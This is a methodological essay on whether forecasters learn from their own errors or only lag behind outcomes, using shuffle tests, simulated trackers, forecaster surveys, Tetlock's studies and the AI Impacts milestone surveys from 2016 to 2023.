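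| Milestone | 2018 forecast | 2021 forecast | Revision | Arrival | Error | Shuffled arrival | Shuffled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 2024 | +1 | 2026 | +3 | 2022 | −1 |
| B | 2025 | 2025 | 0 | 2024 | −1 | 2023 | −2 |
| C | 2028 | 2027 | −1 | 2022 | −6 | 2024 | −4 |
| D | 2029 | 2027 | −2 | 2025 | −4 | 2025 | −4 |
| E | 2030 | 2027 | −3 | 2023 | −7 | 2026 | −4 |

The real revisions and errors have a correlation of 0.90, and a conventional test gives a p-value of 0.04. The panel seems to have moved its dates in the right direction.

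The researcher can use the covariance to test this with the shuffle. The average revision is −1 and the average error is −3. Milestone A's revision is 2 above average and its error is 6 above average, which gives a product of 12. The products for the other four are 2, 0, 1 and 8, so the total is 23 and the covariance is 23 / 5 = 4.6.

Five arrival dates can be arranged in 120 ways. The covariance averages 3.6 over all of them, entirely because of coupling. It ranges from 1.6, in the arrangement shown in the table, to 5.6, so it is always positive. In 27 of the 120 arrangements, or 22.5 percent, it is at least 4.6, so the apparently impressive result is ordinary for these pairs of forecasts. With twenty milestones there are too many arrangements to list, so the researcher would draw several thousand at random.

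The slope is a poor statistic for this test. In the shuffled columns the covariance is at its minimum, but the slope is 1.0, compared with 0.35 in the real data. The slope also depends on the variance of the errors, which changes with every shuffle.

If the real covariance had been unusually high, the researcher could have concluded that the revisions contained information about when the milestones would arrive, but not that the panel had learned from these errors, because nobody knew them in 2021. The panelists might have read the news between the two surveys. When the outcomes come before the revisions, as with yearly benchmark scores, a high covariance suggests that forecasters responded to the outcomes, but a tracker would respond to them too.

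Shuffling is valid only if, under the null, any outcome could equally well have belonged to any milestone. This condition fails when a survey mixes easy milestones with very hard ones. A panel may revise distant dates by five years and nearby dates by one because distant dates are vaguer. If it moves both later, the largest upward revisions belong to the milestones that arrive last, so the covariance in the real data is high even if the panel has no new information. The remedy is to shuffle only among milestones of similar difficulty.

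Shuffling also fails when the data are successive values of one series. If scores rise every year and the revisions also happen to grow, the two will be related in the real order but not in the shuffled ones. The researcher has to simulate instead.

### Simulating a tracking forecaster

The tracking null has lag as well as coupling, because the simulated forecaster responds to each outcome with a fixed gain. If the gain is zero, only the coupling remains, so the coupling-only null is a special case of the tracking null.

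Suppose a single forecaster's scatter has a standard deviation of 5 points and the surprises have a standard deviation of 10. If both follow bell curves and each run draws new surprises, we can calculate the spread of the slopes exactly.

| Null model | Average slope | Middle 95% of slopes, 10 outcomes | Middle 95% of slopes, 40 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling only (gain 0) | 0.20 | −0.25 to 0.65 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
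| Tracking (gain 0.3) | 0.44 | 0.04 to 0.84 | 0.27 to 0.61 |

If the real forecaster's slope is 0.70 with ten outcomes, it is too steep for coupling alone, so she probably responded to the results. But the slope is well within the tracker's range, so it isn't evidence that she did anything more than the tracker does. It also doesn't show that she failed to learn, because the range is wide enough to include many forecasters who did learn.

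With 40 outcomes, a slope of 0.70 would rule out this tracker too, but not tracking in general, because a tracker with a gain of about 0.63 would have an average slope of 0.70. The researcher would have to check whether her outside evidence allows a gain that high. If it doesn't, error correction becomes a more serious possibility, but to test it directly she would need a statistic that detects changes in the forecaster's rule.

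The rule might also be wrong for reasons unrelated to learning. The tracker responds in the same proportion to large and small surprises. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* used 63,601 forecasts of company sales and found an S-shaped relation between revisions and later errors. Analysts revised too little after ordinary news and too much after extreme news. A null model with a single gain could fail on such data merely because a few extreme events strongly influence the slope.

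### False rejections in short records

A statistical test at the 5 percent level should reject a true null model 5 percent of the time, but the usual formulas can be badly wrong for short records of slow-moving quantities.

In *Are Inflation Expectations Rational?*, Andolfatto, Hendry and Moran (2005) measured how often a standard test for bias in inflation forecasts wrongly rejects rationality. They built a computer model of an economy in which people have rational expectations, simulated it 1,000 times for 80 quarters, and applied the test to each run. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the test rejected rationality in 12.5 percent of the runs. The rate rose to 17.1 percent when people could not see the central bank's inflation target and had to infer it.

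Andolfatto and colleagues expected the hidden target to be the main cause, but the length of the record and the persistence of the series seemed to matter more. The next table gives results from a version without monetary surprises.

| Share of runs rejected | 80 quarters | 160 quarters | 250 quarters | 500 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts one quarter ahead | 17.7% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 12.3% |
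| Forecasts four quarters ahead | 41.2% | 29.7% | 20.7% | 15.2% |

More data lowered the rates, but even 125 years of it did not bring them down to 5 percent. Making the economy's productivity shocks fade quickly lowered them more. With 80 quarters of data and almost no persistence in these shocks, the one-quarter rate fell to 5.6 percent.

Economists have known since the 1980s that standard tests reject true models too often when the series are highly persistent. Mankiw and Shapiro (1985), in *Do We Reject Too Often?*, showed this by simulation and found that the problem is worse after researchers remove a trend. Campbell and Dufour (1991), in *Over-rejections in rational expectations models*, report how often a 5 percent test rejects a true null with 100 observations. When the predictor kept 90 percent of its value from one period to the next, the rate was 5.2 percent if surprises in the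 outcome were unrelated to the predictor's later values, and 8.1 percent if they were strongly related. When the predictor kept 99 percent of its value, the rate was 18.4 percent.

Stambaugh's *Predictive Regressions* derives the bias behind many of these false rejections. A short stretch of a slow-moving series varies around its own average, which may be far from the true long-run level, so the series seems to return to normal faster than it does. If the series is the predictor in a regression, and its surprises are correlated with surprises in the outcome, this error also biases the estimated slope. Estimated persistence is too low by approximately (1 + 3*r*) / *T*, where *r* is the true persistence and *T* is the number of observations. With *r* = 0.95, that is 0.19 for 20 observations and 0.05 for 80. Stambaugh's formula gives the slope's bias by multiplying this negative error by the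 ratio that connects the two kinds of surprise. If the ratio is −1, the slope is 0.19 too high with 20 observations.

Simulation can account for this bias without a separate correction if the simulated histories are as short and as persistent as the real one, because their slopes then have the same bias. But the researcher has to estimate the persistence accurately, which is hard to do from a short record.

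Campbell and Dufour propose a simpler test that does not require this knowledge. It counts how often the forecast error is positive when the predictor is above its average to date, or negative when the predictor is below that average. If the errors are equally likely to have either sign whatever happened before, each comparison is a fair coin toss. The test can check whether errors are unpredictable, but it can't test the tracking null, because a sluggish forecaster's errors tend to keep the same sign for several rounds.

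Overlapping horizons make false rejections more common. If someone forecasts the next year's inflation every quarter, a jump in oil prices can affect four of her errors in a row, and 80 forecasts cover only 20 separate years. Andolfatto and colleagues applied a standard correction for this overlap, and their test still rejected rationality in 34 to 38 percent of the runs in the main version of the model. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, found that using overlapping observations increases the bias in the slope, even though it provides more observations. At long horizons, the bias grows in proportion to the horizon divided by the length of the record. It is therefore close to its worst when a panel makes a ten-year forecast every year for twelve years.

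### Three hundred experts and ten outcomes

A large panel can make a few questions look like a lot of data. If 300 experts forecast ten questions that have since been resolved, there are 3,000 errors, but all the experts face the same outcome on each question, so an unexpected result affects all 300 errors.

Let these shared surprises have a standard deviation of 9 points, and let the experts' personal differences have a standard deviation of 3. The variances are 81 and 9. The shared part averages out over ten questions and the personal part over 3,000 answers, so the variance of the average error is

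81 / 10 + 9 / 3,000 = 8.103

and its standard error is 2.85 points. A researcher who treated all 3,000 errors as independent would calculate 90 / 3,000 = 0.03, for a standard error of only 0.17. She would think the average was about sixteen times more precise than it is. The 3,000 errors are worth 90 / 8.103, or about 11 independent ones.

Asking 30,000 experts would leave the standard error at 2.85, whereas adding ten questions would reduce it to 2.01. The ten outcomes also may not be independent, since one technical advance can bring several AI milestones forward. If the surprises have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the ten questions are equivalent to only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent ones.

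The learning regression is also limited because every expert faces the same outcome on a given question, so their errors differ only because their old forecasts differ. If these differences are pure scatter, the slope within each question is 1, even if nobody responds to any outcome. Comparisons among the 300 experts can therefore reveal scatter and lasting bias, but the researcher has to rely on differences between the ten questions to study how the panel responds to results.

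She has to preserve this structure in her null models. In a shuffle, all 300 experts should receive the same reassigned outcome for a question. If she shuffled the 3,000 outcomes separately, chance effects would average out, and the range of simulated values would be much too narrow. A simulation should likewise use one outcome per question for the whole panel, and include any news that would have moved all the experts' forecasts together.

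### When the parameters change

A null model with a single gain assumes that forecasters updated their forecasts in the same way throughout the record. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) provide evidence against this in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis). They regressed later errors on earlier revisions separately for 24 members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each of whom had made more than 50 usable forecasts of US inflation between 1969 and 2014.

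Over the full period, 14 of the 24 seemed to have no predictable errors, since neither the constant nor the slope was clearly different from zero. Five had a negative slope, two had a positive slope, and three had only a non-zero constant. Frydman and Stillwagon then tested for sudden changes in the constant and the slope separately, and found at least one change for every forecaster. The constant changed for 23 of them and the slope for 15. The timing, direction and size of the changes differed greatly from person to person.

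The number of changes found depends on the method. An older procedure, which allows the constant and the slope to change only together, found changes for 13 of the 24. Breaks are also hard to identify reliably in records this short, and three of the changes in slope fell in the first or last year of the data, where a few unusual forecasts could have caused them.

The slope for the consensus forecast has also been unstable. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor describes a study with Frydman in which the slope was 1.12 for the 1970s but 0.07 for 1980 to 2019. When they let the data determine the dates of the changes, the slope was clearly positive only from 1972 to early 1974. Stillwagon later found that the consensus clearly under-reacted only after 1999, according to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter that summarises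 his article. According to both studies, one slope for the whole period is misleading, but they differ on when forecasters under-reacted.

This weakens the case for taking the gain from an earlier period. Suppose a panel had a gain of 0.2 during ten quiet years and its slope rose to 0.6 in the next ten. The panelists may only have begun to follow the news more closely, but using the old gain would make the new slope look like learning.

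A shift in the averages between periods can create a slope even if errors and revisions are unrelated within each period. For example, if errors and revisions both average near zero in quiet years, but near +10 and +6 respectively in turbulent ones, pooling all the years gives a slope of about 0.6. The researcher can guard against this by analysing the periods separately, or by letting the simulated forecaster's gain and average error change between periods. Either choice widens the range of slopes consistent with the null model, so she needs more outcomes to reject it.

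Frydman and Stillwagon believe forecasters change their methods as the economy changes in unforeseeable ways. Some of those changes in method might be error correction, but the regression can also break when the forecaster keeps the same rule and the economy changes. If surprises used to be permanent and now fade within a year, a tracker with a fixed gain of 0.5 goes from under-reacting to over-reacting, and the regression slope changes sign.

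## What would separate learning from lag?

Sometimes no analysis of forecasts can separate learning from lag. An analyst who smooths benchmark scores and a colleague who corrects for 30 percent of each error publish the same forecasts. The forecasts can still match even if the colleague also checks her past errors for a pattern each year. When smoothing is already the best linear forecast, its errors are uncorrelated with each other, so she finds no reliable pattern and keeps her method. A longer record would not help distinguish the two analysts. Economists call smoothing and error correction observationally equivalent explanations of these forecasts.

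If a forecaster's predictions depend only on past outcomes, her past errors do too, so a researcher can always rewrite a rule about errors as a rule about outcomes. Even "raise the gain after three misses on the same side" can be rewritten as a complicated response to the last few outcomes. A researcher who has only the forecasts can therefore rule out simple trackers, such as one with a fixed gain and growth rate, but not every possible tracker. To go further, the researcher has to ask the forecaster beforehand how she would respond to her errors, or control whether she can see her record.

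### Patterns that a simple tracker would not produce

If a forecaster's rule does not suit the series, her errors will show a pattern. Correcting for that pattern should change her forecasts in ways that a fixed rule would not.

| What the researcher measures | Simple tracking | Error correction | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent bias | Shrinks to a floor, then stays there | Falls below the floor | The series changes to suit the old rule |
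| Assumed growth rate | Stays the same | Moves in the direction of repeated misses | News about future growth |
| Gain | Does not depend on runs of misses | Rises after misses on the same side | Scatter in the forecasts |
| Width of intervals | Depends only on the horizon | Grows when outcomes fall outside too often | A more volatile series |
| Response to own and colleagues' errors | No extra response to own record | Stronger response to own record | Reversion to the mean |

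A tracker's bias can shrink too. Suppose scores rise by 13 points a year while the forecaster assumes 8, and her gain is 0.5. Each year she removes half of her last error, but the wrong growth rate adds 5 points of new error. If she starts 30 points too low, her errors are 30, 20, 15, 12.5 and 11.25. They approach a floor of 10, which is the 5-point mistake in growth divided by the gain. If she corrects the growth rate after her second miss, her errors are 30, 20, 10, 5 and 2.5. So a researcher should look for a bias that falls below the tracker's floor, not just one that shrinks.

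Even that is not conclusive, because a forecaster who changed nothing would also have errors of 30, 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 if actual growth slowed from 13 points to 8 in the third year. The researcher can check the scores for a slowdown, but it may be hard to see in a few noisy years.

Another approach is to check whether forecasters' records contain patterns they could have used. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster Efficiency, Accuracy and Disagreement*, studied the 50 most frequent contributors to the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1990 and 2017. For each forecaster, he fitted a line relating outcomes to forecasts and used it to correct new forecasts. If the line was outcome = 1 + 0.5 × forecast, for example, he would replace a forecast of 4 percent growth with 3 percent. He used only forecasts and outcomes available at the time, so the forecaster could have made the same correction.

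Some forecasters were persistently more accurate than others, but the evidence for these differences became much weaker after the correction. If the less accurate forecasters had already been removing the patterns in their errors, the correction should have changed little. This result concerns gaps between forecasters and does not by itself show that the average forecast improved. Clements also notes that forecasters may have aims other than minimizing squared error, so a pattern in their errors may not be a mistake.

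### Revisions to the growth rate

A survey that asks about several dates at once can reveal the growth rate a forecaster assumes. Suppose she predicts 76 for next year and 84 for the year after, which implies growth of 8 points a year. The score turns out to be 86. If she tracks with a gain of 0.5 and keeps the same growth rate, her next two forecasts are 89 and 97. If she also raises her growth rate to 13, they are 94 and 107. The 5-point difference between the one-year forecasts could easily be scatter or a higher gain, but the gap between her forecasts for the two dates has grown from 8 points to 13.

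The main confounder is news. A forecaster who reads about new chips or a large investment has a reason to expect faster growth even if she has forgotten her past errors. A researcher could compare benchmarks with similar prospects but different records of forecast error. If news explains the change, the forecaster should raise her predicted growth rate for all of them. If she raises it only where her forecasts have repeatedly been too low, error correction is more plausible.

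A tracker with one gain for the level of the score and another for the growth rate is also harder to rule out. If the second gain is 0.1, a miss of 10 points raises the growth rate by 1 point, whether it is the first miss or the fifth in a row. A forecaster who updates this way will eventually remove a steady bias without ever reviewing her record. A forecaster who looks for patterns in her misses might leave the growth rate alone after one miss and raise it sharply after three. The timing of the change is therefore more informative than its total size, but seeing it takes several rounds of forecasts.

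### Does the gain respond to a run of misses?

*Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* looks for changes in the gain. An error-minimising forecaster raises her gain after two misses on the same side, which suggest that she is moving too little, and lowers it after misses on opposite sides, which suggest that she is overshooting. A surprise-minimising forecaster does the same, but only when her latest error is larger than she expected. The study compares both with a forecaster whose gain never changes.

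The study measures the gain in each round by dividing the revision by the previous error. It then tests whether the gain tends to rise after errors in the same direction, and whether it does so more strongly after large errors. In 18 laboratory experiments, 801 students made 41,490 price forecasts with their full record of predictions and outcomes on the screen. The forecasts mostly fitted the surprise-minimising rule.

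The professionals, whose current-quarter forecasts run from 1980 to 2024, gave less consistent results. They contradicted the surprise-minimising rule on ten of the 21 outcomes and fitted the error-minimising rule on another seven. They fitted the surprise-minimising rule on only two, the Treasury bill rate and core consumer inflation. Their average gain was above 1 for eight outcomes, although revisions to these rolling forecasts can include expected growth.

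The seven outcomes that fit the error-minimising rule are the most direct evidence of error correction in these data, but scatter can produce the same pattern. Suppose a forecaster always moves halfway from her last published forecast to the latest score. She forecasts 50 and the score is 60, so her rule gives 55, but scatter moves her forecast to 62. Her measured gain is 12 / 10, or 1.2. The next score is also 60, so her error is −2, and she moves halfway, to 61. Her measured gain falls to 0.5 after misses on opposite sides, as error minimisation predicts.

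If scatter had made her forecast 51 instead of 62, her measured gain would have been 0.1. Her next error would have been +9 and her next forecast 55.5, so her measured gain would have risen to 0.5 after two misses on the same side. That rise also fits the prediction, although her true gain was 0.5 throughout.

Scatter can also imitate the surprise-minimising rule. Two points of scatter change the measured gain by 1 if the previous error was 2 points, but only by 0.1 if it was 20. The measured gain therefore moves up or down almost at random after small errors and more regularly after large ones. The gain was unchanged in only 3 percent of the students' forecasts. The study treats this as evidence against a constant gain, but even a little scatter would make unchanged gains rare.

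The direction of the distortion depends on the kind of scatter. Suppose the forecaster who said 62 by accident returns to her settled view of 55 and moves halfway from there, to 57.5. Her revision is −4.5 and her error was −2, so her measured gain rises to 2.25 after misses on opposite sides. Such scatter might have contributed to the ten contrary results. Professionals also had only three to six usable forecasts each on average, depending on the outcome, very few for detecting a change in anyone's gain. Running the same test on simulated forecasters with a constant gain and realistic scatter would show how much of the pattern remains unexplained.

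### Wider intervals

Suppose a forecaster's 80 percent intervals have contained the outcome only four times in ten, instead of eight. If her errors follow a bell curve centred on her forecasts, she needs to make the intervals about 2.4 times as wide, so an interval from 70 to 82 would become roughly 61 to 91. A simple tracker would move the centre after each result but keep the old width.

More volatile scores would give everyone a reason to widen their intervals, whatever their records. A researcher can allow for this by comparing panel members who forecast the same outcomes. If members learn from their records, those whose intervals missed most often should widen them most. But some of these members will have happened to give unusually narrow intervals, and they would probably give wider ones next time even if they learned nothing.

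### Own errors and colleagues' errors

The same difficulty affects a test of whether a forecaster responds more strongly to her own error than to a colleague's. Everyone on a panel sees the same outcome, so any extra response to her own error might seem to come from her own record.

Suppose Ann and Ben both expect a score of 50, but scatter makes Ann say 46 and Ben say 54. The score is 60, so Ann's error is 14 and Ben's is 6. Each then moves halfway from 50 to the score and says 55, so Ann revises by 9 points and Ben by 1. Neither of them used their error to revise, but Ann's error and revision are both 8 points larger than Ben's because her first forecast was 8 points lower.

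A regression makes the false result look even more convincing. Suppose a researcher explains each member's revision by her own error and a colleague's error. The surprises have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scatter has one of 5, and everyone tracks with a gain of 0.3. If *v* is the surprise and *s* is a member's scatter, her error is *v* − *s*. Apart from any new scatter, her revision is

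0.3*v* − *s* = own error − 0.7*v*

The researcher cannot observe *v*, but both errors contain it. The best linear estimate of *v* gives each error a weight of 100 / (2 × 100 + 25), or 0.44. The coefficient on a member's own error is therefore 1 − 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.69, and the coefficient on her colleague's error is −0.31. These coefficients make it look as though forecasters learn from their own mistakes and discount other people's.

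The gap between the two coefficients measures how fast members' differences from their colleagues fade. It is exactly 1 here, at any gain, but it would be 0.4 if 60 percent of each member's difference carried over to the next round.

Asking the panel twice before the outcome would show how much the differences between members fade without news. That helps, but the outcome can also bring trackers closer. If each member moves halfway from her own view to the same score, the distance between any two members halves.

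Random assignment would be a better solution. The researcher could give every forecaster the full list of outcomes, then show half their own past errors and the other half a colleague's. Reversion to the mean should be about the same in both groups, because chance decided who saw which record. If the forecasters who saw their own errors changed their growth rates or intervals more, that would be evidence that seeing their own records affected their forecasts.

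### Learning that still looks like lag

A forecaster who fails all of these tests may still have learned something. In simulations by Farmer and colleagues, forecasters who initially expected too little persistence in interest rates under-reacted even while they were improving their estimates of that persistence.

In these simulations, one part of the interest rate returns to normal over time, while changes to the other part are permanent. The temporary part keeps 95 percent of its value each quarter, but the forecasters initially expect it to keep about 40 percent. Permanent changes account for 30 percent of the variance of new shocks, but the forecasters initially expect less than 10 percent. They know the correct form of the model and update by the rules of probability. After 275 quarters, or almost 70 years, their average estimates have moved towards the true values but are still well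 short of them.

Each mistake makes the other harder to correct. If a rise in rates lasts longer than expected, the temporary part may fade more slowly than the forecasters thought, or more of the shocks may be permanent, and it is hard to tell which from the data. The forecasters learned much faster, but still took decades, when Farmer and colleagues almost eliminated the permanent part and told them so.

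On average, 16 to 19 percent of each error carried over into the next, depending on the horizon. The slope from regressing later errors on revisions was between 0.18 and 0.41, which a researcher could easily mistake for a fixed reluctance to revise forecasts.

When Farmer and colleagues used actual US interest rates, their forecasters' estimate of how much of the temporary part survives each quarter rose from 0.76 in 1951 to around 0.9 near the end of the data in 2019. This raises the share of a temporary deviation that a forecaster expects to remain after a year from one third to two thirds. That is a large change in her forecasting rule, but the share rises by an average of less than 5 percentage points per decade, which would be hard to detect in a ten-year record with some scatter.

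These forecasters could not have used the patterns in their past errors to do better, because they had already extracted what the data could tell them, given their starting beliefs. At every date they expected their future errors to be free of such patterns. Strictly speaking they were tracking, since they applied the same Bayesian procedure throughout and never needed a list of errors, but they were also learning about interest rates. A simple lag model may therefore fit a panel well even if the forecasters are learning something that takes a century to learn.

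The significance of a failure to learn also depends on the series being forecast. Farmer and colleagues expect people to learn quickly when a pattern repeats often, as daily and yearly cycles in the weather do. Repeating the same error for ten years is therefore stronger evidence against a forecaster of winter temperatures than against a forecaster of long-run interest rates.

### Committing to a revision in advance

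The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts for almost 20 years. To test whether they changed their minds enough, he asked them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the world was right and if a rival view was right. These answers, together with their confidence in their own view, determine how much the outcome should change that confidence.

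Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident in a theory that progress on a benchmark is about to stall. She thinks a score above 60 has a 20 percent chance if the theory is right and a 70 percent chance if it is wrong. Her overall probability of such a score is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 30 percent. If the score does exceed 60, these probabilities commit her to lowering her confidence in the theory to 0.16 / 0.30, or about 53 percent, a drop of about 27 points.

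Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who combine many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, reports that when a result surprised them, foxes adjusted their confidence by about 59 percent of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by about 19 percent. In one example, confidence would fall from 80 to 64 percent for a typical fox and to 75 percent for a typical hedgehog. In some exercises, hedgehogs adjusted their confidence in the wrong direction.

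The main advantage of this design is that the expert sets the standard herself, so the researcher does not have to estimate the right gain. It also comes closer to measuring error correction than a study of ordinary revisions does, because an expert who loses confidence in a theory because it predicted badly will probably rely on it less in her next forecasts. But the outcome is also news about the world, so a drop in confidence does not prove that she reviewed her own record.

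Random scatter in forecasts can also look like updating. If the expert normally says 75 percent but happened to say 80, she will tend to drop 5 points later even if she ignores the result. The typical hedgehog moved about that far. Such accidents should cancel out across many experts, unless the researcher selects the most confident ones.

Experts who had been wrong often defended themselves. Collins describes some who said they had nearly been right, or that they had made the right mistake because it is better to be safe than sorry. Some hedgehogs complained that the questions covered too short a period. Almost nobody excused a rival's failed forecast as nearly right. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how well such defences protect experts' beliefs.

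Some of these excuses may be sound, since a near miss can be real evidence for a theory, but experts choose them after seeing the result. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, an analysis from 2022 and 2023 of forecasts first collected in 1988 and 1997, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "Bayesian reputational bets". The schools would have to agree in advance which results count against whom.

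Forecasters may also correct too little because they misremember their forecasts. Many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. A forecaster who said 50 but remembers saying 55 will think she missed a score of 60 by 5 points instead of 10, so she may correct only half of her error. Foxes were less prone to misremembering, which may be one reason they moved further.

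A researcher could extend the design from theories to forecasting rules. Before the next three results, she could ask a forecaster, "If all three scores are 10 points above your forecasts, what growth rate will you use after that?" If the forecaster says he would raise it from 8 to 13, but leaves it at 8 when the misses occur, he has failed to make a correction he considered right.

### A forecaster who cannot see earlier forecasts

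A negative control is a test case without the supposed cause, so any effect in it must come from something else. For learning from one's own errors, the control would be a forecaster with no access to her earlier forecasts. If her revisions follow her errors as closely as other forecasters' revisions follow theirs, the relationship does not depend on access to earlier forecasts.

Language models make convenient controls because a researcher can start each forecast with a fresh prompt. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) did something similar for a different purpose in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* They matched 203 Metaculus questions with news articles to form 1,613 pairs. They asked each model for two forecasts in separate prompts, one as of the question's date and one as of a later date with the article included. They then compared the change between the two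 with the change in the human forecasts on Metaculus.

The models revised their forecasts in response to news, but inconsistently and usually by less than the human forecasters did. They had no access to their earlier answers, so they could not have been anchoring on them. Small revisions can therefore occur without any attachment to an old forecast, and they do not by themselves show that a human panel is stubborn.

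The comparison may exaggerate the models' caution. Each model saw only the title and headline of one article, while the people on Metaculus could use everything published up to that date. Yuan and colleagues checked 20 pairs by hand and found that 90 percent of the articles were relevant, but a relevant article may not be the one that changed the crowd's forecast. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently. Yuan and colleagues compared the models with other forecasters rather than with final outcomes, so their study does not test whether revisions follow errors.

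A full negative control could have three groups that all see the same news and the same list of past outcomes. This design is a proposal, not a description of Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

- One group would see no earlier forecasts.
- Another would see its own earlier forecasts and errors.
- The last would see another forecaster's forecasts and errors, labelled as its own.

Forecasters need the list of outcomes because, without it, a record of their errors would also give them missing data about the series. If the group without a record had a slope of 0.44 between revisions and errors, that slope would be the baseline, and the researcher would not have to assume a gain or an amount of scatter. If the group with its own record also had a slope of 0.44, the record would have made no measurable difference to the slope.

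The researcher should also compare the growth rates and the remaining bias. A forecaster who sees her old answer may stick to it, which would reduce her scatter and lower the slope even if she was also learning from her errors. The group with the false record helps separate these effects. If its record shows forecasts that were all too high and the other group's shows forecasts that were all too low, forecasters who use their records should adjust in opposite directions, even though both groups have seen the same news.

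If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may include the outcomes or published reviews of old forecasts, so the researcher should use events that happened after training ended. She should also repeat each prompt many times to measure how much the forecasts vary.

People are harder to use as controls because they remember their past forecasts. In the student experiments, a researcher could hide the record from half of the participants, who might remember their last few forecasts but probably not all fifty. An expert panel would need newcomers with a similar background as controls, making each forecast from the evidence available at the time. If the newcomers' forecasts drifted the same way as the panel's, the panel's drift would not be evidence that it learned from its own errors. If they drifted differently, the cause might be the panel's record or its longer experience with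 the questions.

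## Did AI researchers' milestone dates respond to errors between 2016 and 2023?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks. The tasks include folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker. AI has since done some of them, so the researchers' dates can be checked against what happened and against the dates researchers gave later.

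### Who answered

In 2016, 352 researchers took part, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. In 2022, about 740 took part, chosen in the same way. For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The response rate fell from 21 percent in 2016 to 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023.

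Alexander reports that only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. The other 94 percent had no earlier errors of their own in the survey to correct. They may have known how the field's predictions had turned out, but they are closer to a control group of newcomers than to a panel of repeat respondents.

Researchers estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that a task would be feasible. The others gave probabilities for set years, which tends to produce later dates. Each person saw only a few tasks, so the 2016 medians are based on few answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists how many people gave dates for 20 of the tasks, with between 10 and 26 people per task.

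### How good were the 2016 dates?

Levermore (2023) judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, against about 9 that the 2016 respondents had expected. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their forecasts. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the task was achieved, 0 if not), so lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times nearer. He concluded that the researchers had done fairly well.

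The researchers were right about how many tasks AI would achieve, but it is much less clear that they were right about which ones. Giving every task the same 28 percent chance, which spreads the expected 9 successes evenly, would have scored 0.22. To test whether the researchers knew which tasks AI would achieve, Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks. He did this only once and got a score of 0.31. Under his scoring method, the average over all possible reassignments is 0.27, and about 11 percent of them score at least as well as the real forecasts. He also rounded most forecasts down to 10, 50 or 90 percent, which put 24 of the tasks at 10 percent, so a finer score might show more skill.

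Alexander scored the 2016 median dates and found six too early and six too late. He found nine of the 2022 medians too late and none too early, but none could have been shown to be too early when he was writing in 2023, because the earliest was 2024. AI had already achieved three of those nine tasks before the 2022 survey began, which is stronger evidence against the 2022 forecasts.

Whether a task has been achieved is partly a matter of judgment. Alexander marks turning a video into a 3D scene and transcribing accented speech as achieved in his first table, but as not achieved in his later ones. Levermore counts both as achieved, but not the history essay, which Alexander counts. Zhang and colleagues consider the task of beating professionals at all Atari games achieved in March 2020, while Alexander and Levermore do not. Anyone using these data to relate revisions to errors therefore has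 to choose whose judgments to calculate the errors from.

### Most dates moved toward 2027

In Alexander's comparison, the median task's expected date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, an advance rate of 0.5, but most tasks' dates did not move at that rate. Dates moved much later for tasks that the 2016 respondents expected soon, hardly moved for tasks they expected in 2026, and moved much earlier for tasks they expected in the distant future.

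The table compares these changes with three null models. In the first, the forecaster always predicts that a task is the same number of years away. In the second, the forecaster predicts 2027 for every task. In the third, the forecaster adjusts only for the years that passed without the task being achieved. The averages come from Alexander's figures and the last column from the 10, 50 and 90 percent dates in Levermore's article, but neither Alexander nor Levermore made these comparisons.

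| Median date in 2016 | Number of tasks | Average move by 2022, in years | Same distance | Always 2027 | Quiet years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 9 | +5.5 | +6 | +6.3 | +2.5 to +3.6 |
| 2023 to 2024.5 | 4 | +4.1 | +6 | +3.4 | +4.0 to +4.2 |
| 2026 | 15 | +2.3 (median +1) | +6 | +1 | +1.1 to +2.3 |
| 2036 | 1 | −4 | +6 | −9 | +2.3 |
| 2046 to 2066 | 3 | −22.3 | +6 | −27.3 | +1 to +3 |

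Phone banking illustrates the last column. In 2016, the median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance within 3 years, 50 percent within 6 and 90 percent within 10. After six years without success, half of the original probability remains, and half of that falls before the date with a 75 percent chance. On a straight line between the 50 and 90 percent dates, that is year 8.5. The quiet years alone therefore justify a move of 2.5 years, but the date moved by 5. (The column leaves out tasks already achieved by the 2022 survey, and also the computer game Angry Birds, because its 90 percent date had been reached.)

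The constant-distance forecaster does well only for the nearest tasks. The quiet years account for most of the change in dates in the middle of the table, so the small shift from 2026 to 2027 needs no further explanation. Only the forecaster who always says 2027 gets the direction right in every row, and she can do this without knowing what had happened to any of the tasks.

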